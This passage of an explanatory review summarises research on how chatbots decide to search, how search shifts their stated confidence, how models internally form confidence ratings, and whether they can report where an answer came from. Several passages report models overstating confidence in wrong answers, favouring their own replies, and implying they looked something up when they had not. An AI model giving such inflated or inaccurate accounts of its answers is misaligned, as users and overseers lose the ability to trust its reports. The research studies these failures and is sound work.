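Some chatbots also search much more often than others. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Part of the difference comes from the operator's standing instructions. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat,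 its searches fell from 634 to 478. It still searched far more often than GPT-5.3-chat under the same instructions, so most of the difference came from the models.

All four models gave better answers to the prompts on which they did not search. An automated judge rated GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy at 3.97 out of 5 on the prompts it answered without searching and 3.50 on those where it searched. Searching still helped, because the model scored only 2.81 on the prompts where it had searched when it was made to answer them without search. Search did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6's factual score on the prompts where it chose to search, which was 3.29 with search and 3.41 without.

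### Search can make wrong answers sound surer

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how search changes a model's confidence. It tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with three billion weights, in three set-ups. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, the prompt told it how to use a search tool. In the third, the researchers had also used reinforcement learning to train it to search, rewarding right answers. The search tool fetched passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

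To make the comparison fair, they averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. They did the same for mathematics problems, replacing the search tool with one that runs code. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from more than one page.

| Test set and tool | Mean confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
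|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 mathematics, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, with no warning when the results fail to answer the question. Because those results often share words with the question, the model may take them for support. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the errors that Kale found. When asked who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one of Kale's models searched for "OKF CEO"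 without the year, found a page about a later chief executive, Renata Avila, and gave her name instead of the correct answer, Pavel Richter.

Search also raised the small model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, so some increase in its overall confidence was justified, but not the increase on questions that it still got wrong. Its confidence in its wrong answers was already 88% before it could search, and the 7 points that search added would be hard for a user to notice.

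There is another reason not to apply the result directly to chatbots. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that a model trained with the same method, called Search-R1, searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues therefore measures how searching affects confidence largely without the first effect, in which a model skips the search because it is already sure. In a chatbot that chooses when to search, both effects occur together.

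A larger model, GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are extremely hard to answer without browsing. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, lists the original results. Without browsing, GPT-4o got 0.6% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 69%. With browsing, it got 1.9% right and had a calibration error of 82%. When almost every answer is wrong, the calibration error is nearly the same as the average confidence, so these figures imply that browsing raised GPT-4o's confidence from about 70% to about 84%. A partial rerun by Inspect Evals found calibration errors of 56% without browsing and 80% with it, though the browsing test covered only the first 276 questions. GPT-4o is an old model, and few users ask questions this difficult, but failed searches clearly did not lower its confidence in this test.

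### Extra passages raise confidence even when they add nothing

If search inflates confidence because models treat any results as evidence, useless results should raise confidence too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this on open models with seven or eight billion weights. They gave a model one passage that contained the right answer, then added two of another kind: irrelevant, on topic but without the answer, or supporting a wrong answer.

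Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence, although the passages gave no new information about the question. Confidence also became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which fell by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 15.7% for a model of similar size distilled from DeepSeek R1. On-topic passages that did not answer the question had a similar effect.

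Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration the most. The models chose one of the answers and reported about the same confidence as they had with the correct passage alone, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third. A person who read two sources that contradicted a third would normally become less sure.

Chatbot users see tone more often than a confidence figure. Yigit-Sert (2026) studied tone in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, using 100 questions about common misconceptions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of fetched documents.) GPT-4o got 74 right from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B got 49. With three misleading passages in the context, each model gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it had previously got right.

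Yigit-Sert rated by hand how assertive the wrong answers sounded, from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher after misleading passages than after ordinary Wikipedia passages. On a two-point scale, that means they went from mostly hedged to almost entirely definite. This is probably because a misleading passage gives the model a clear statement to repeat, while an ordinary passage that doesn't answer the question leaves it uncertain. The sample was small and the ratings were subjective, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

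Search can also lead a model to answer when it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on questions that had an answer but made models worse at declining questions that had none, such as those built on a false premise. Models were better at declining when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer.

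### Good evidence can improve calibration

Search can improve or harm calibration, depending on the documents it returns. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested open Llama and Qwen models with different mixtures of helpful and unhelpful documents. On English questions, they estimated a Llama model's confidence from how often 16 sampled answers agreed. The Brier score, where 0 is perfect, was 0.127 with no documents and 0.192 with ten unhelpful ones. When one of the ten documents supported the right answer, the score improved to 0.026. Ten unhelpful documents also made the models refuse questions they could have answered without them, so bad results can make a model too cautious as well as too confident.

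Retrieval can raise the probability that a model gives to a correct answer it would have given anyway. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that models answered correctly both with and without a relevant document. The document made the answer significantly more probable in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions.

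These results are compatible with NOVA's. Zhou and colleagues compared good evidence with none, and Liu, Wang and colleagues started with good evidence and added distractions. A web search usually returns both good evidence and distractions, so its effect depends on the quality of the results. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, search improved forecasts about economics and sports, but it often made no difference to forecasts about politics, science and technology, or made them worse.

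Confidence can also fall during a long search. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), AI agents stated their confidence at each step of long tasks that required many tool calls. Their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. This made them less overconfident, but they succeeded on only about 31% of the tasks.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), models had to say how confident human experts were in statements about climate and health. Accuracy was 89.3% with search and 48.7% for models that only reasoned. This result is less relevant here than it looks, because a search can find the experts' own assessment but not the chance that the model's answer is right.

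### Kale's calibration figures do not add up

Kale makes the broadest claim that search inflates confidence, reporting that all four commercial models became overconfident once they could search. The study's figures do not hold up. If they did, it would be the best evidence available because, unlike most of the studies above, it tested recent models on the live web.

If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, the size of its ECE has a limit. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap in each group is at most 1 minus the accuracy of that group. Averaging over the groups gives

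$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \le 1 - \text{overall accuracy}$$

GPT-5 got 90.7% of the older facts right with search on. Even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 0.093. Kale reports 0.17, and the other three models exceed their limits as well:

| Model, with search on | Accuracy | Highest ECE from overconfidence | Reported ECE | Reported Brier score |
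|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 0.093 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8% | 0.132 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.6% | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

An ECE above the limit is possible only if the model was underconfident in some groups, which contradicts the description of a general inflation. The Brier scores also suggest underconfidence. Wrong answers can't add more to a Brier score than their share of all answers. That share is 0.093 for GPT-5, so about 0.2 of its reported score of 0.29 would have to come from right answers to which it gave low confidence.

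The reported accuracy figures for GPT-5 and Sonnet are also too high to be consistent with Kale's before-and-after counts. GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and got 524 of them right. Even if it had got all 128 questions on which it didn't search right, its accuracy would have been 83.3%, but Kale reports 90.7%. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives at most 82.4%, against a reported 86.8%. The gap is larger for both models' scores without search. GPT-5 could have got at most 46.6% right by these counts, but Kale reports 75.5%.

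With a lower accuracy, GPT-5 could have an ECE of 0.17, but only if it had stated nearly 100% confidence on almost every answer. Its Brier score would then be below 0.2. No single correction makes all the figures agree.

Kale does not report the average confidence with and without search, so a reader cannot tell whether confidence went up when search was on. The study's appendix gives the prompt used to request an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and reports that a second wording produced similar ratings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Those correlations show that the two wordings ranked answers in much the same way, but they don't measure the effect of search on confidence.

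Haiku's accuracy counts are consistent throughout, so they are still sound evidence that it searched mainly on questions it could not answer from memory. The numbers of recent-fact questions that each model failed to search for are also consistent. Search may still have made these four models overconfident, since smaller models and GPT-4o behaved that way, but Kale's figures can't be used to support that claim or to measure the effect.

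### Confidence after a search still helps to rank answers

Overconfidence matters less if a model still gives higher ratings to the answers that are more likely to be right. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were run as research agents on BrowseComp and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each final answer. Both models were badly overconfident, and neither was right more than 53% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. But answers rated below 70% were almost never right, and answers rated above 95% were right more than twice as often as answers overall.

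Ou and colleagues used the ratings to improve the agent's accuracy by having it start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, for up to ten attempts. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of fewer than four attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from all ten attempts gave an accuracy of only 47.5%.

The prompt may have caused some of the overconfidence. It told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find one, according to the full text printed in the 2025 version of *BrowseConf*. An agent following these instructions has to present its best guess as a finding. A chatbot with other instructions might be better calibrated.

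A user therefore has strong reason to doubt an answer that a research agent gives a low rating, but only weak reason to trust one that it rates highly. Neither rating shows whether a given claim came from a web page, because every answer in this experiment came from an agent told to search.

### Training search agents to report doubt

Xuan and colleagues then trained their small models to state their confidence more accurately after a search. The obvious reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. If $q$ is the stated confidence, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. At 0% confidence both earn 0, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving bad answers and stating 0% confidence. With this reward, the ECE of the three-billion-weight model on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

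Their alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much the model's stated confidence affects the reward. The reward is now at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer is always rewarded more. If the true chance of being right is $\pi$ and the two constants are equal, the expected reward is still highest when the model reports that chance as its confidence, $q = \pi$.

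With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions rose slightly, to 45.5%. The ECE fell to 0.303, which is still poor, and the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.699. On a set of factual questions that the training had not covered, the ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The largest model in the study had seven billion weights, so leading chatbots might respond differently to this training.

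Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge whether each passage could answer the question before answering it themselves. The models then had to ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on memory if no passage helped or if the passages contradicted one another. About 2,000 training examples were enough to lower Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266 and raise its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. Training on the same answers and confidence figures, without the judgments about passages, lowered the ECE only to 0.353.

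The third rule could produce wrong answers on the live web. After a company changes its chief executive, older and newer pages will disagree, and a model that falls back on memory will give the old name. The rule suits questions with stable answers, like those the researchers tested.

A developer can also correct a model's confidence figures afterwards, without changing the model, to match its accuracy on test questions. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) did this for a model's confidence that it could answer without retrieval, and the ECE fell from 0.618 to 0.029. But a correction fitted to answers from memory may not hold after a search. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted a correction before any retrieval and applied it as three models fetched more evidence. It improved calibration after one or two retrievals but worsened it after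 three, for all three models. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different accuracy, depending on how much the model has looked up.

### How much does a sure answer reveal about a search?

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot searches for half of its answers, and that 90% of the searched answers and 80% of the unsearched ones sound sure. The chance that a sure answer involved a search is

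$$P(\text{searched}\mid\text{sure}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5 + 0.8\times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 0.53$$

Before reading the answer, the user would have put the chance of a search at 50%. The sure tone raises it by three points. An unsure answer changes the estimate more, because 10% of the searched answers and 20% of the unsearched ones sound unsure. The chance that an unsure answer came from a search is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%.

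The example assumes that search makes answers sound surer. If models mostly skip the search when they are already sure, the two percentages could be reversed, with 80% of searched answers and 90% of unsearched ones sounding sure. An answer that sounds sure would then be slightly less likely to have involved a search, at 47%.

The share of answers that involve a search matters far more than either assumption. The table below uses the search rates that Amani and colleagues measured, but its figures for tone are still invented.

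| Model | Measured share of prompts with a search | Chance of a search if the answer sounds sure (90% of searched, 80% of unsearched) | The same, with the percentages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 84% | 81% |

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on which model is answering, and the tone changes it by only a few points. The search rates also depend on the setting. In real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in about 3%. Those conversations include earlier periods, when chatbots searched less, and many messages that needed no facts.

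A confident tone would be good evidence of a search only if answers written without a search rarely sounded confident. If a chatbot searched for half of its answers, and 90% of those but only 10% of the rest sounded confident, a confident answer would have a 90% chance of involving a search. The memory tests in the previous section make this pattern very unlikely, because models with nothing to consult often stated high confidence, even when they were wrong.

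None of these studies measured the two percentages directly in a chatbot that chooses when to search. Xuan and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without a search tool, and the BrowseComp figures compare GPT-4o with browsing on and off. Kale came closest, recording both a confidence rating and the number of searches for each of the 783 older facts. The study reports accuracy by number of searches but not confidence, though anyone with those records could quickly calculate it. Many chatbots display a record of their searches, which is easier for a user to check and much better evidence of a search than tone.

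## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is of Claude Shannon's birth date, it may reply "95%". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how such ratings arise in Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity researchers can record and change. They found that the model forms an assessment of its answer as it finishes answering, then draws on that assessment when asked for a rating. Later work suggests that the assessment is more closely related to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is true.

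### Worked out on request or stored with the answer?

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out a rating from the question and answer only when the prompt asks for one. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model forms an assessment while answering, keeps it in its internal activity, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

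The test relies on the order in which a model processes text. At each token, Gemma computes a long list of numbers, called its state here, and revises it through 62 layers. A mechanism called attention lets the state at each token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The state at the line break can't contain information from the request, which comes later. If the final rating depends on confidence information already present there, Gemma did not compute that information in response to the request.

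However, the prompt began by introducing an answer that the model had "previously provided", which may have prompted an assessment. The experiments therefore show that an assessment can form before the model is asked for a rating, but they don't show that one forms for every sentence a chatbot writes.

### Interfering with the stored assessment

In *steering*, researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's state and watch how its output changes. Here the pattern was the average difference between the model's states for 25 answers with high confidence ratings and 25 with low ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right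 after the line break had no effect.

*Patching* tests whether restoring one state is enough to bring back a behavior that the researchers have disrupted. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. *Noising* instead leaves the answer intact and replaces one state with an average. Doing this at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, but doing it at the next token had no effect.

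Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break states between questions to test whether the state carried an assessment of the answer or only its content. When an answer with a high confidence rating received the state from a question with a low rating, its rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused less change, so the state carried information about confidence in particular.

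Finally, the researchers *blocked attention* between chosen tokens to find the route the information takes. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. This counts against the just-in-time hypothesis, under which the colon would need to attend to them. With a shortened prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer's words to the line break, and from there to the rating.

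This direct route appeared only with the shortened prompt. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, and the information probably travels through them too. With the full prompt, stopping every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings. Letting only the line break read it reduced the figure to 40%, so the line break is not the only relay.

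Most of the results also held for a smaller Qwen model and for other kinds of questions. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect. The reasoning text probably held the same information in several places.

### What the stored state adds to token probabilities

The stored assessment could simply be a summary of the token probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting Gemma's ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and their minimum. Together, the six explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The state at the line break explained a further 38%:

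$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{state and probabilities}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}} = 0.38$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Gemma produces the first token of its answer from the state just before the answer. Interfering with that state also left the ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

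A model's separate evaluation of its answer is not necessarily more accurate than the answer's token probabilities. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The average token probability of the answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75. Much of what the stored state adds must therefore be about something other than correctness.

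A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before being told that they could either commit to the answer, so that a fictitious user would see it, or reply "I don't know". On average, their ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

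This gap could arise even if the ratings reflected only the evidence for an answer. If a model declines to answer whenever its rating falls below some threshold, the rating will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. So Kumaran removed everything the ratings shared with token probabilities. In the four models that answered without reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

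Kumaran also studied Gemma 4 31B's internal activity with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from that activity. A probe applied just after the answer predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned that decision. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, a probe for the decision reached 0.68, so most of this signal appeared during answering, as expected under cached retrieval.

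### The same answer gets a higher rating when it is the model's own

If the rating partly reflects commitment, it should depend on whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models and multiple-choice exam questions. They placed each of the four options in either the model's own reply or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The models rated the same option higher when it was in their own reply, by 18 percentage points on average when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

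The researchers had chosen the answers, and three of the four options were wrong, so the higher ratings did not come from better evidence. The size of the effect varied widely, and in Llama 3.1 70B it was only 1.5 points for percentages and 2.5 for phrases.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced part of this bias to particular components in two models with about three billion weights. They replaced wrong answers in the model's earlier replies with correct ones and selected the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for a high confidence rating. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the difference.

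These components responded to a change of answer, whether or not the new answer was true. In one example, the model had wrongly given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect" instead of "politician". Across such cases, the correct answer reduced the preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" by 7.7, and an absurd one such as "board game" by 8.7. But the result depends on which cases are examined. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence and the ten most important components were entirely different, so even these small models sometimes responded to the truth.

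Weakening the first set of components reduced Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.063. A stronger intervention lowered ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger intervention probably brought the average rating closer to the model's accuracy but made the ratings less informative about individual answers.

### How training texts may shape the rating

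A model may also have learned what a statement of confidence usually looks like. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed TracVC to investigate this in OLMo models, whose training data are public. After a model answers a question and states a probability that it is right, TracVC searches the training data for ten texts that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for confidence and the stated probability.

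To estimate a text's influence, TracVC calculates how the model's weights would change if it trained on that text, and how they would change if it trained on the exchange with the user. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the higher the influence score. TracVC compares every text about the question with every text about confidence and computes a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the text about the question has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the text about confidence has more influence}}$$

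A ratio above 1 means texts about the question usually have more influence. The table gives the ratios over five sets of questions, separately for pretraining, when the model learns from a very large body of text, and for later training, when it learns to act as an assistant.

| Model | Pretraining texts | Later training texts | Both | Share of pairs won by texts about the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
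| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Only the largest model leaned towards texts that merely express confidence, but such texts can influence the smaller models too. When OLMo-7B rated its answer about the genre of "Foxy Brown", one of the most influential texts discussed how to write confidence intervals in statistics.

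Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13-billion-weight model is little evidence for that. The search for related texts is also crude, because it matches words rather than meaning. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, it returned a grammar exercise about a book called *Alcatraz Versus the Evil Librarians*.

A more serious problem is that the influence scores cover the whole exchange, including the question, the answer and the request for a rating. When Xia and colleagues left out the rating itself, the ratio for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the scores reveal little about why the model stated 90% rather than 60%. TracVC therefore gives some support to the idea that models imitate the language of confidence, but it doesn't show how much of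 a particular rating is imitation.

Later training has a clearer effect on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities also rose, by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 0.03.

### A model can hold a better estimate than it reports

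Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked separately for signs of accuracy and of stated confidence inside models with seven or eight billion weights. When a model only answered questions, a probe used its internal state before the answer began to estimate how often it would be right over 50 attempts. These estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true rates. When the model only rated how likely it was to answer correctly, a second probe predicted that rating.

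Each probe reads its property along a particular direction in the model's internal activity. The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. This figure alone is weak evidence that the two properties are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy was a stronger test. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, so the rating hardly depended on those directions.

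Miao and Ungar then corrected the ratings by steering the model's stated confidence on each question towards the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The models' internal activity therefore contained useful information about accuracy that their ratings did not reflect. Cacioli similarly describes the uninformative ratings of small models as a readout failure.

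Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning makes the mismatch worse, but their result can't show that the reasoning itself distorted the rating. When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. The prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers recorded the model's state before it had written any reasoning. The result may show an effect of asking for two things at once.

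*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* describes another case in which a model's internal activity contained a signal of doubt that its wording did not express.

This 2026 study examined cases in which Qwen3-4B expressed certainty when it should have expressed uncertainty. Amplifying 20 uncertainty-linked internal features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected about 94% of these cases. Because every case needed a less certain reply, the figure does not measure how often the same change would spoil replies that were rightly certain.

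Miao and Ungar's findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. A model can form a real assessment of its answer, store it and use it for the rating, but the rating can still omit other information about accuracy and favor answers the model has already given. Miao and Ungar asked for a forecast before the model answered, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating afterwards. But Kumaran and colleagues found a similar separation after the answer in Gemma 4, where the directions for correctness and for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

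Better reporting would not always make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. In Gemma 4, the probe for correctness did no better than the model's ratings and token probabilities combined. On those factual questions, the model's internal state after answering seems to have held little further information about which answers were wrong.

### An assessment of the answer is not a record of its source

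All these experiments concern whether an answer is right or whether the model will change it. None gave a model web pages to consult or compared answers from what the model learned in training with answers from context. A rating of "Almost certain" could therefore come with an answer from either source.

The route that Kumaran and colleagues traced also gives a reason to doubt that a model checks the source again when it rates its confidence. At the final colon, the model hardly needed to read the question or the answer directly, because the information it used had already moved to later tokens. If the same thing happens after a web search, the retrieved page could raise or lower the rating through its effect on the stored assessment, without the model rereading the page. No one has yet tested this with retrieved pages. Models may also store separate information about where an answer came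 from, which matters when a user asks for the source instead of a rating.

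## Can the model say where its answer came from?

A user can ask a chatbot where it got Claude Shannon's birth date. The chatbot's reply, called a *source report*, may contain two kinds of claim. "I searched the web" describes an action, and it can be checked against a record of the model's searches. "I took the date from the Wikipedia article" describes what influenced the answer. This claim would be false if the model fetched the article but wrote the date from memory, and the search record wouldn't reveal the error.

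A model's report of where its answer came from deserves only limited trust. In a controlled experiment, such reports depended on information left over from the process of answering, so the models were not simply making them up. But nobody has measured how often these reports are right in ordinary use, and in tests many models have implied that they looked something up when they had not.

### An experiment with Paris and Tokyo

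In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues studied how a model comes to report where its answer came from. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a simple factual question. They told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models already knew. After each answer, they asked the model whether it came from the document ("context") or from what the model already knew ("knowledge"). The questions came from a pool of 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, painters and similar subjects.

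| Document | Answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting: names Paris as France's capital | Paris | context |
| False: names Tokyo as France's capital | Tokyo | context |
| Irrelevant: names Ottawa as Canada's capital | Paris | knowledge |
| Neutral: describes snow melting on hills | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, so they could attribute any later change to their own interference.

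The researchers considered three explanations for the reports. The model might reread the document when asked about the source. It might check the answer against its own knowledge, so that an answer that conflicts with it, such as "Tokyo", would point to a document. Or it might use information it stored while answering.

That information would be in the *key-value cache*. For each token it processes, a model computes two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value. The software caches both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. When the model processes a later token, it uses the stored keys to determine how much attention to give each earlier token, and it takes in information from the values. A token's cache entries also depend on the text before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different entries after a sentence about Paris than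 after a sentence about snow, so the question's entries can carry information about the document.

### The report follows the stored state

The first test changed the document after the model had answered. The researchers gave a model a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, and it answered "Tokyo". They then replaced the document's cache entries with those of an irrelevant sentence, kept the entries for the question and answer, and asked for the source. The model still reported "context". Deleting the document's entries did not change the report, and neither did inserting a supporting sentence after a model had answered "Paris" from memory. These results held for every report in all four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document, so they were evidently not rereading the document to produce the report. The unchanged reports were also correct, because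 the original sentence was the source of "Tokyo".

The second test kept the document and changed the stored state. The researchers took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one after the supporting sentence and one after the neutral sentence. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The second run's text was unchanged and its document was only about snow, but the model now reported "context". The opposite transplant made a model report "knowledge" with the supporting sentence still in its context. In all four models, every eligible report followed the transplanted entries. Since the answer was "Paris" both times, the models can't have been judging the source from the answer alone.

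The researchers also steered the stored values in the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average difference between the values after a supporting sentence and after an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted a multiple of it:

$$d_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_i\bigl(\bar V_{\ell,i}^{\text{supporting}} - \bar V_{\ell,i}^{\text{irrelevant}}\bigr), \qquad V'_{\ell,t} = V_{\ell,t} \pm \alpha\, d_\ell$$

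Here $i$ runs over facts, $V_{\ell,t}$ is the value stored for token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The researchers computed separate directions for the question and the answer from some types of fact and tested them on others. At $\alpha = 3$, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the model and the document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

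Steering at three times the natural size might have effects that never occur in normal use, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reversed no more than 43% of reports. Another test largely removes this worry. The researchers copied from one run to another only the part of the keys and values that lay along the fitted directions, at its natural size. This changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Copying everything except that part changed at most 1.1% of reports.

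Steering could also change which source supplied the answer, so the stored information affects the answer itself as well as the label given afterwards. When the researchers steered the models towards memory while they were still answering, OLMo switched from the document's answer to its own in 71% of runs and Qwen did so in 51%, against their instructions.

### Was the document used, or only available?

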